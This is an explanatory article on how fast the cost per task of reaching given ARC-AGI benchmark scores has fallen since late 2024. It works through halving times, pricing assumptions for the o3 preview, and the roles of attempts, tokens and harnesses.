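# The falling cost of ARC-AGI scores as evidence for AI timelines

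## What is an ARC-AGI score, and why does it come with a price?

ARC-AGI is a series of artificial intelligence (AI) tests made up of abstract puzzles that the tested system has not seen before. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series and tests commercial AI models on it. Most people can solve most of the original puzzles without practice, but for years language models could solve few or none. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

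Scores then rose quickly, and ARC Prize began publishing costs alongside them. The cost of reaching a given score has since fallen steeply. This matters for AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability or effect) because a skill that costs thousands of dollars per use will probably spread much more slowly than one that costs cents.

### The puzzles

Each puzzle, or task, starts with a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid of at most 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colors. A single hidden rule turns each input into its output. The solver has to infer the rule from the pairs and construct the output for a new input.

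Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the test, includes a task whose output grids show a diagonal line continuing until it hits a red obstacle, then rebounding. Without any written explanation, a person sees the bounce in the examples and draws it on a new grid. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) estimates that tasks of this generation take people about 30 seconds on average.

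The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and get every cell right, with no partial credit. It currently gets two attempts per test input (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Each task follows its own rule, so memorized answers should not help. The tasks assume only what small children know: that objects persist and can be counted, and that shapes have insides and symmetries.

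ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but uses harder rules, often several that interact or change with context. People need about 300 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If people need 10 actions for a level and an AI system needs 100, the system scores 1% on that level, the square of one tenth. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in one of the two test conditions that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes.

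All three versions of ARC-AGI divide their tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone may study the public tasks and develop systems on them. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses to decide its prize competition. ARC Prize obtains verified scores by running commercial models on the semi-private set, which is unpublished and contains 100 tasks in ARC-AGI-1, 120 in ARC-AGI-2 and 55 games in ARC-AGI-3. This set is only semi-private because the models run on their providers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the providers. It requires them not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some leakage over time is possible.

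### One model, many scores

Language models that answered straight away had roughly one score each on a given set of tasks. In September 2024 OpenAI released preview versions of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such models tend to get more answers right the longer they reason. The computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training, is usually called test-time compute, and a score means little unless the reader knows how much of it was used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) concluded within a day of the release that there was no longer an objective way to report a single number.

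The simplest control is reasoning effort, a setting offered by many providers that governs how much a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 41% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. The smaller o4-mini went from 21% to 42%. Some of the additional reasoning is wasted. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers charge by the token.) Chollet and colleagues report an extreme case in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

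A developer can also have the model produce many candidate solutions and pick among them. The two-attempt rule allows this because it limits only the answers a solver submits, not the drafts it makes. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 small programs for every task and ran each one on the demonstration pairs to see which worked. This raised the model's score on the public evaluation tasks to 43%, from 9% by itself. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of points. ARC Prize also points out that blind search without AI can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1, although beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether a solver has a good grasp of the puzzles or did a great deal of search.

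A model's score and cost also depend on its harness, the software that passes it the task, stores its notes and returns its answers. The company Poetiq built a harness that makes Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its own solutions. Chollet and colleagues report that it raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. GPT-6 Astra has twelve scores on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, one for each combination of six effort levels and two harnesses, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%.

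More reasoning does not always cost more. In the plainer of Astra's two harnesses, a run at maximum effort scored 62.7% for about $26,000, while a run with reasoning switched off scored 35.2% for almost $50,000. Presumably a model that works out a game early needs fewer turns to finish it. The static puzzles don't allow this saving, because each task takes one answer rather than a long series of moves.

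### How the price is worked out

A test of an o3 preview in December 2024 made cost a fixed part of the results. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two settings. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, but the second run took about 172 times as much computation. Reporting the two percentages without that fact would have been misleading, and in his report on the test Chollet declared efficiency a required metric from then on. When ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later, ARC Prize (2025) extended the requirement to all its reporting. It chose dollars because they allow the most direct comparison between AI systems and people, who also cost money to hire. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* called accuracy figures without a cost "marketing, not science", arguing that a developer can buy accuracy.

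The calculation is simple:

cost per task = (tokens used × listed price per token) ÷ number of tasks

The smaller o3 run, for instance, used 33.5 million tokens on 100 tasks. At $80 per million tokens, that comes to about $27 per task, though ARC Prize has changed the price it assumes for this model more than once. Under this formula, cost per task can fall because a model uses fewer tokens or because tokens get cheaper.

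ARC Prize uses the retail price, so the figure is what a customer would pay. It may be well above or below what the provider spends on electricity and chips, and it includes the cost of training the model only to the extent that the provider recovers that cost through its prices. Each published result comes from a single run. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, or $100 per task on the 100 tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and its leaderboard leaves out systems that cost more. The foundation evidently made an exception for Astra, whose runs all cost over $17,000. Because of the limit, there is the least public data on the most expensive ways of getting a high score.

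In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the test, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) found that cost per task spans five orders of magnitude across systems. Any claim about "the price of ARC-AGI" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which price.

Suppose system A solves 70% of the tasks at $1 per task, system B solves 90% at $30, and system C solves 65% at $4.

The **fixed-score price** is the lowest cost per task at which any system reaches a chosen score at a given date. For a score of 65% it is $1, because A is the cheapest system that reaches it. For 80% it is $30, because only B scores that high. The **record price** is the cost per task of the best score yet reached, which here is also $30. A and B make up the **price-score frontier**, the set of systems for which no other system is both cheaper and at least as accurate. C is not on the frontier because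 A is cheaper and scores higher.

Suppose that over the next year, system D reaches 90% at $3 and system E reaches 97% at $60. The fixed-score price of 90% has fallen by nine-tenths, while the record price has doubled. Someone who followed only one of these prices would get the wrong idea about whether AI problem solving was getting cheaper.

ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different levels of effort. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, by ARC Prize, reports that the lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases, so a model's last few points cost the most to gain. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, also draws this kind of score-against-cost frontier for its own index.

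### Efficiency as the definition of intelligence

ARC Prize has a further reason for plotting cost, which goes back to Chollet's paper of 2019. Chollet argued there that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. A chess program is strong at chess and can do nothing else. He proposed to define the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Apart from weights and averages, each task contributes this quantity:

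(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level a system reaches on a task. Generalization difficulty is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap between what is enough to solve the training examples and what new cases require. Priors are the part of the solution the system already contained before it started learning, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed less information is more intelligent.

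*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition captured the whole concept, and offered it as one useful definition among several.

The formula's denominator contains information, not computation or money. *On the Measure of Intelligence* mentions computation efficiency, but as an alternative that others might want to add for special purposes. Dollars per task are therefore a stand-in, and Chollet's December 2024 report called cost an initial proxy. They can mislead, because a model that had practiced on a million similar puzzles might answer new ones in a few cheap steps. It would look efficient on the leaderboard, but the formula would rate it low because the practice counts as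 experience. The action count in ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the original idea, because it measures how much a player must interact with a new game before mastering it.

The 2019 paper supports the fixed-score price. Chollet argued that the efficiency of systems can't be meaningfully compared when they end up at very different levels of skill, and that a comparison has to fix a threshold they all reach. The fixed-score price does this, but the record price's threshold moves with every new record.

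Price matters for an economic reason, however one defines intelligence. A score shows that a system can do a task at some expense, but whether many people can have the task done depends on what the system costs them and what the alternative costs. Chollet compared these costs in December 2024. The o3 preview was then several times as expensive as a person, even at its cheaper setting, but he expected the ratio to improve dramatically over the following months and years. He told readers to plan for such abilities to become "competitive with human work within a fairly short timeline".

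That is a forecast about price, and we can check it against the prices published since. It also covers more than colored grids, because Chollet had in mind a system that adapts to tasks it has never seen. The question is whether the falling price of an ARC-AGI score shows when AI will solve unfamiliar problems cheaply enough for wide use, and whether it shows this any better than the scores do.

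## How fast has the price of a given score fallen?

In December 2024 the o3 preview became the first system to solve 87.5% of ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks. ARC Prize now puts the cost at $4,560 per task. In July 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a small model that anyone can download. It solved 89.0% at $0.02 per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

The price of scoring at least 87.5% fell 228,000-fold in under 20 months. That figure depends partly on which score is tracked and partly on the price assumed for a model that OpenAI never sold. The price fell a long way under every reasonable choice of score and assumed price, but the speed of the fall varies a good deal.

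### The verified prices

The table lists results that ARC Prize verified on the semi-private sets, grouped by the score they pass. Vahdati and colleagues took several of the prices from ARC Prize's leaderboard for their survey.

| Threshold | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% or more | December 2024 | o3 preview (OpenAI) | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
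| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 98.0% | $0.52 |
| | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| ARC-AGI-2, above 54% | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| ARC-AGI-2, about 85% | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | $13.62 |
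| | later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | about 85% | $1.87 |

A multiple such as 228,000 is hard to compare with other multiples, because they cover different lengths of time. The halving time solves this. If a price falls at a constant rate, then

halving time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(starting price ÷ final price)

The logarithm is the number of times the price halved. For the first threshold in the table, the price fell from $4,560 to $0.02, a factor of 228,000, and log₂(228,000) is about 17.8. The o3 result dates from December 20, 2024 and the DeepSeek result from July 31, 2026, 588 days later. Dividing 588 days by 17.8 halvings gives one halving about every 33 days.

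Two prices alone can't show whether the rate of decline was constant, so the rows in between are a useful check. The price fell 392-fold in about a year up to GPT-5.2 Pro, halving about every 41 days. It then fell another 582-fold in about 230 days, halving every 25 days. From the first row to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the price fell about 8,800-fold in 14 months, which again gives a halving time close to 33 days. The rate varied, but by less than a factor of two.

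ARC Prize reports the DeepSeek price to the nearest cent, so the true figure could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents. The total fall could therefore be anywhere from 182,000-fold to 304,000-fold, so the multiple is best rounded heavily. Rounding has little effect on the halving time, which depends on the logarithm of the total fall and only varies between 32 and 34 days.

The price of a given score on ARC-AGI-2 has fallen at a similar pace, though over a shorter period. The price of a score above 54% fell 393-fold between December 2025 and July 2026, halving every 27 days. The price of a score near 85% fell sevenfold within months. None of these prices involve the o3 preview, so they are the better evidence that the fall on ARC-AGI-1 wasn't just an artifact of one very expensive run.

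### How the threshold changes the answer

Around the end of 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a model built to be cheap, scored 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.17 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro, less than six points higher, cost 68 times as much. Someone who cared about 84% would thus have seen most of the price fall over by New Year, while someone who cared about 89% would have seen most of it still to come:

- Near 89%, the price went from $11.64 to $0.02 by the end of July, a 582-fold fall.
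- Near 84%, it went from $0.17 to at most $0.02, an 8.5-fold fall and a halving about every 75 days.

"At most" is needed because DeepSeek's model also reached 84.0% at its low effort setting, which presumably used fewer tokens, but ARC Prize's summary gives a price only for the maximum setting. If the low setting cost half a cent, the price of a score near 84% would have fallen 34-fold, halving about every 45 days. That is still much slower than the fall near 89%.

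Since December 2024, the price has fallen by the same factor at both thresholds, because the $4,560 run was the first verified result above either of them and the DeepSeek model is the cheapest in the table above both. But near 84% the price fell about 27,000-fold in the first year and then more slowly, while near 89% the decline sped up.

A slightly lower threshold changes the starting price as well. The o3 preview's smaller run scored 75.7% for $26, so the price of a 75% score has since fallen 1,300-fold, halving about every 57 days. At a threshold of 76%, the starting price jumps to $4,560 and the halving time drops back to 33 days. This difference arises because ARC Prize ran the preview at two widely separated settings with no results in between, not because of any change in AI.

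Earlier systems provide a check on the $26 figure, because their developers paid for models that were on sale. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) collects several of these costs. Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o cost roughly $400 per task. Later in 2024, Berman had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 write Python programs, scored them on the demonstration pairs, and had the model revise the best ones over several generations. This system reached 53.6% at about $29 per task. Berman's 2025 system used xAI's Grok 4 to evolve plain-language instructions in the same way, and reached 79.6% at $8.42. Going from $29 for a score in the fifties to $0.02 is a 1,450-fold fall, which again means the price halved about every two months.

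Yet a score in the fifties already cost far less than $29. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the test, reports that the ARChitects team won the 2024 prize competition with 53.5%. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of such entries at $0.15 to $0.20 per task. Measured from that starting point, the price has fallen only about tenfold, or by half every six months. The comparison is loose, since the contest used the private set and its entrants built systems only for these puzzles. It also understates the fall, because a system that only needs 53% could presumably be cheaper than one that scores 84%. Still, it means that much of the fall in the price of a moderate score came from general-purpose models catching up with specialized ones.

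The halving time on ARC-AGI-2 is just as sensitive to the threshold. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a blog post, points out that GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 52.9% for $1.90. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% for $15.72, so lowering the threshold from 54% to 52% cuts the starting price by a factor of eight and lengthens the halving time from 27 to 41 days. At a threshold of 33%, the starting price is the $0.23 at which Gemini 3 Flash scored 33.6%. That price has since fallen only about sixfold, halving every three months.

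The scores themselves are too noisy for such fine distinctions. With 100 tasks, a system whose true success rate is 89% will typically land about three points above or below that in a single run:

standard error = √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.03

A difference of one or two puzzles can determine whether a price counts. At its second-highest effort setting, the DeepSeek model scored 87.0%, half a point short of the o3 preview. If the maximum setting had also missed the threshold, the lowest price in the table would still be $0.52, and the halving time over the same 588 days would be 45 days rather than 33.

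### What did the o3 preview cost?

OpenAI confirmed that the version of o3 it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. The tested version has no price, but its token use is known. It used about 335,000 tokens per task in the smaller run and about 57 million in the larger one. ARC Prize has converted these counts into dollars three times, and each time it had to use another model's prices.

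| Estimate from | Price list | Price per million tokens | Smaller run, per task | Larger run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | about $600 | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first two token prices are the estimated costs divided by the token counts. The runs are the same in every row. The estimated cost rose tenfold in March 2025 because OpenAI had published a price for o1-pro that looked like a closer match, and it fell by more than four-fifths in December because o3-pro looked like an even closer one.

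Several figures are therefore in circulation, and some don't fit any single price list. *ARC-AGI-2*, written while the o1-pro prices applied, gives $200 for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger. But the larger run used about 170 times as many tokens, so if the smaller one cost $200, the larger should have cost about $34,000. ARC Prize's own results table appears to mix two price lists. Its row for the smaller run on 400 public tasks gives $167 per task, or about $600 per million tokens, while the other three rows use $80 per million. At that lower rate, the $167 would be about $22.

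The starting price also depends on which tasks are used. The $4,560 figure is the average cost per task on one hundred particular puzzles, under one assumed price. On the public tasks, the preview's larger run scored higher, at 91.5%, for less than half as much, $1,900 per task. It needed fewer tokens there, perhaps because the tasks were easier for it.

This uncertainty in the starting price has a tolerable effect on the halving time, which is 29 days if the starting price was $30,000 and 34 days if it was $3,000. Even if the current estimate is ten times too high and a fair price would have been $456, the halving time would be 41 days. The effect is limited because a factor of ten is only 3.3 halvings, out of a total of almost 18.

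Multiples, by contrast, change when the starting cost is revised. Two of them became well known in late 2025. One was a claimed 300-fold fall in the cost of ARC-AGI-1 performance, from $200 per task for the preview's smaller run to roughly $0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The December revision lowered the smaller run's cost to $26, which reduces the fall to about 39-fold.

The second multiple is 390, which Vahdati and colleagues also use. It compares GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 with the preview's larger run at the revised price of about $4,500. The larger run cost about $30,000 under the o1-pro prices that ARC Prize used until that month, which would have made the multiple about 2,600.

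So the revision shrank the earlier claim by a factor of almost eight but didn't affect the later one, which already used the revised prices. The published figures of 300 and 390, which came out weeks apart, are close only by coincidence. Under the original prices they would be 300 and 2,600, and under the revised prices 39 and 390. The gap arises mainly because one comparison starts from the preview's cheap run and the other from its expensive one.

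### Failed calls and chosen endpoints

Even for models with a public price, a published cost can include spending on requests that returned no answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that combines several commercial models and has them judge each other's solutions. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task in ARC Prize's official run, and 76.11% at $19.69 in its developer's run on the public tasks. The paper attributes the difference mainly to unreliable connections to the providers. In the public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded. The rest failed because of rate limits, timeouts or server errors, and the system had to retry them. The paper assumes that the problem was at least as bad in the official run, and that retries increased its cost.

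That explanation is plausible, though the two runs also used different tasks. If it is right, technical trouble alone doubled the price, which equals about a month of apparent progress at a halving time of 33 days. A later result could then be cheaper partly because the provider's servers were less busy.

The same paper compares its own measurement of its system's cost, $19.69, which is lower than the official figure, with GPT-5.2 Pro's official cost of $15.72, and concludes that the two are comparable. By official figures, its system costs two and a half times as much. Scores on public and semi-private tasks aren't directly comparable either. Among systems with both kinds of score on ARC-AGI-1, Vahdati and colleagues found that the semi-private score was on average 10.8 points lower. On ARC-AGI-2, the average gap was only two points.

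A few entries on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* are provisional. It notes that some costs are estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, pending a new test, and that one ARC-AGI-2 score is based on partial results and o1-pro pricing.

The choice of dates also affects the measured rate of decline. The price of a fixed score falls in steps, because it stays the same until a cheaper system appears. Measuring from the day a record was set to the day a much cheaper model came out starts at the top of one step and ends at the bottom of another, which makes the fall look faster than it would between two dates picked at random. If the measurement ends the day before the DeepSeek result, when the lowest price in the table for 87.5% was $0.52, the halving time is 45 days.

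The first run to reach a new score is also unusually expensive. In December 2024, OpenAI wanted to find out how high the preview could score and had little reason to economize, so it drew 1,024 samples per task. Perhaps 200 samples would also have reached 87.5%, but no one published such a run. Vahdati and colleagues suspect that most of the 390-fold fall came from drawing fewer samples in parallel.

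Missing cost data creates a bias in the opposite direction. Only 9 of the 80 papers in one of their tallies report both a score and a cost. At various dates there may well have been cheaper systems whose cost nobody recorded, so the true price of a given score could have been lower than the published one. This is more likely to affect moderate scores, which many research groups can reach, than scores near the record.

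### What a small budget buys

We can also fix the price and track how the score changes. ARC Prize's competition does this by setting the same computing limits for every entrant. It runs on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Entrants submit a program that runs on Kaggle's computers without internet access, so it can't call a commercial model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the target for 2026 was 85% on the private set.

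The 2025 competition ended that November. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, ahead of teams with 16.53% and 12.64%. ARC Prize (2025) gives the winner's cost as $0.20 per task, while the leaderboard lists the limit for Kaggle systems as $50 for 120 tasks, or $0.42 per task. The two figures are probably consistent, because a contest run covers both the semi-private and private sets, and $50 for 240 tasks is about $0.21 per task.

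ARC Prize released the 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set, and that four teams passed 85%. The best score on contest hardware had risen from under 25% to over 90% in about a year. ARC Prize deferred the exact computing limit for 2026 until the start of the competition. Its leaderboard still described the $50 budget in mid-2026, and if that budget applied, the winner could spend $0.20 to $0.40 per task.

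Participation also grew. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, while the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 competitions together drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. More attempts make a high best score more likely even if the typical entry doesn't improve, but this can hardly explain a rise of 67 points, since three other teams also passed 85%.

Commercial models show the same movement at several budgets on ARC-AGI-2.

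| Approximate budget per task | Best scores in late 2025 | Best scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 24.0% (NVARC, $0.20); 33.6% (Gemini 3 Flash, $0.23) | 61.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, $0.04); 91.25% (Fields Model, contest limit) |
| $2 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, $2.20); 52.9% (GPT-5.2, $1.90) | about 85% (GPT-5.5, $1.87) |
| $15 | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, $15.72) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, $13.62) |

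The contest scores come from the private set and the others from the semi-private set, so small differences in the first row mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. Two dollars per task bought a score of about 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 and about 85% in 2026.

Comparing scores at a fixed budget doesn't require a price for the o3 preview, and it avoids spectacular multiples because a score can't rise above 100%. But that ceiling also means that once a cheap system solves nearly everything, the score stops moving, even if the price keeps halving every month. This has more or less happened on ARC-AGI-1, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.0% for $0.52, leaving almost no room for improvement at a budget of a dollar.

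At the bottom of the price range, progress hasn't depended on language models. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that reproduce the demonstration pairs. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per task, at a reported cost of $0.000035 per task. The third-placed team in 2025 scored about the same at more than 5,000 times the cost, though on the private tasks. One change of method can thus make a low score thousands of times cheaper in a year. Combined with NVARC's solution, the program reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

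### The trend that remains

The next table lists the halving times for the thresholds and starting prices discussed above. The last column shows how much the price would fall over a full year at the same rate.

| Threshold and starting point | Fall by July 2026 | Halving time | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5%, from $11.64 (December 2025) | 582-fold | 25 days | about 25,000-fold |
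| ARC-AGI-2, 54%, from $15.72 (December 2025) | 393-fold | 27 days | about 12,000-fold |
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5%, from $30,000 (December 2024) | 1.5 million-fold | 29 days | about 6,000-fold |
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5%, from $4,560 (December 2024) | 228,000-fold | 33 days | about 2,100-fold |
| ARC-AGI-2, 52%, from $1.90 (December 2025) | 48-fold | 41 days | about 480-fold |
| ARC-AGI-1, 75%, from $26 (December 2024) | 1,300-fold | 57 days | about 85-fold |
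| ARC-AGI-1, 84%, from $0.17 (December 2025) | 8.5-fold | 75 days | about 30-fold |
| ARC-AGI-2, 33%, from $0.23 (December 2025) | 6-fold | 91 days | about 16-fold |

The halving times range from about one month to three, and the last column shows how much that difference compounds over a year. A halving every 33 days makes a task about 2,100 times cheaper, while a halving every 91 days makes it 16 times cheaper. A forecaster who picks the wrong one of these two rates will be off by a factor of more than a hundred after a year.

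Prices generally fell fastest in the rows where the starting price comes from a system at or near the record at the time, such as the o3 preview or GPT-5.2 Pro. They fell slowest where an inexpensive model had already reached the score. The price of 84% on ARC-AGI-1 followed both patterns, halving about every 25 days in 2025 and every 75 days at most in 2026. A plausible explanation is that a new score is very expensive at first because someone obtained it by brute force or with the largest model available. The price then falls quickly as ordinary models reach the same level, and more steadily after that. The evidence for the steady phase is thin, since it comes from two thresholds over seven months and from DeepSeek settings that may have cost less than the figures used here.

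Even in the slowest of these comparisons, the price fell more than tenfold a year. For general-purpose models, that is a safe minimum from late 2024 to mid-2026, regardless of the threshold or the price assumed for the o3 preview. Only comparisons with the specialized contest systems of 2024, which were already cheap, suggest a slower fall. Some prices did fall several hundredfold or more within a year, but these were for scores that had only recently become possible.

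## What made the same score cheaper?

A system's cost on one puzzle is the product of three numbers:

cost per task = attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

An attempt is one complete try at a puzzle, whether or not the system submits its answer. ARC Prize published the attempt and token counts for the o3 preview. For each task, the larger run made 1,024 attempts and used 57 million tokens, or about 55,700 per attempt. At the assumed $80 per million tokens, each task cost $4,560.

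We have to estimate DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731's token use from its cost of $0.02 per task. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million output tokens, so $0.02 buys about 71,400 of them. If ARC Prize ran the model twice per task, once for each answer the rules allow, each attempt used about 35,700 tokens. This ignores the tokens in the puzzle, which are few and cost half as much. Because $0.02 is a rounded figure, the true number per attempt could be from 27,000 to 45,000.

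| Factor | o3 preview, larger run | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Fall | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 1,024 | 2 | 512-fold | 9.0 |
| Tokens per attempt | 55,700 | 35,700 | 1.6-fold | 0.6 |
| Price per million tokens | $80 | $0.28 | 286-fold | 8.2 |
| Cost per task | $4,560 | $0.02 | 228,000-fold | 17.8 |

The falls in cost multiply together, so the last column converts them to halvings, which add up and are easier to compare. Fewer attempts account for about half of the total and cheaper tokens for nearly all the rest. The token-price row, unlike the attempts row, depends on the guess about what the preview would have cost. If the preview had cost $600 per million tokens, as o1-pro did, that row would be 11 halvings instead of 8.

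Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold fall in cost up to GPT-5.2 Pro to fewer parallel attempts, and the arithmetic supports this. Going from 1,024 attempts to two cuts the cost 512-fold by itself, which is more than the whole fall. If GPT-5.2 Pro made two attempts, its cost per attempt must have been about 30% higher than the preview's. The cost then fell another 582-fold in seven months. Both models in that comparison made the same number of attempts, so the saving must have come from cheaper tokens, shorter reasoning or both.

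### Why two attempts became enough

Suppose a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the system can recognize a correct answer once it has one. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that chance 87.5%, the system needs

n = ln(0.125) ÷ ln(1 − p)

attempts. That is 207 attempts if p is 1%, 20 if p is 10%, and only two if p is 65%. Training that raises p from 1% to 65% thus makes the puzzle a hundred times cheaper, even if each attempt costs as much as before.

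The preview wasted most of its samples. Six samples per task were enough to score 75.7%, and about a thousand more raised the score by only 12 points. Because puzzles vary in difficulty, a system that stopped sampling early on easy ones would have been much cheaper without being more capable.

The assumption that a system can recognize a correct answer is fairly realistic for these puzzles, because it can test a candidate rule on the demonstration pairs. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin had a model write five candidate programs per task. Choosing the program that did best on the demonstration pairs achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice would have, so the main difficulty was producing a correct candidate.

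In the same experiment, Moghe and Chin used an older DeepSeek model, V3.2, with its reasoning switched off. Answering directly, it solved 15.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They then built a harness in which several copies of the model looked for patterns and another copy wrote a program. If the program failed, the harness sent the model back to look for new patterns. This raised the score to 67.25%, at $0.62 per task. Training has since made such a harness unnecessary. The DeepSeek model of July 2026 scored 89.0% on the semi-private tasks for a thirtieth of that price. A model trained to reason can propose a rule, check it against the examples and drop it within a single answer. This probably explains why tokens per attempt barely fell, since much of the search that used to take many attempts now happens inside each one.

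### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning has become much shorter on some other tests. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarizes a comparison by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model released eight months after an older one matched its score of 27% with nearly 90% fewer tokens.

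Developers now train models directly for efficiency. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the company optimized its GPT-5.6 models for both success and efficiency, so that they take a more direct path through a task. The gains in each release can be small. Joos (2026), in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that DeepSeek's July model uses 12% fewer tokens than its April version.

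A better harness can also save tokens. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and improved how the harness managed the growing record of the game. With these changes, the same model scored 38.3% instead of 13.3% and used a sixth of the output tokens. A better harness can save less on the grid puzzles, because a solver doesn't have to remember a long series of moves.

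### Cheaper tokens

The price of a token depends mainly on how much computation the model needs to produce it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides the network into parts and sends each token through a few of them, so the model can store a lot without needing much computation per token.

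Developers can also get more out of a model of the same size. The July version of V4 Flash has the same architecture and token price as the April version, but scores ten points higher on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026). The improvement came from further training, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes. Developers often improve small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. When a cheap model improves like this, a given score costs less even though token prices haven't changed.

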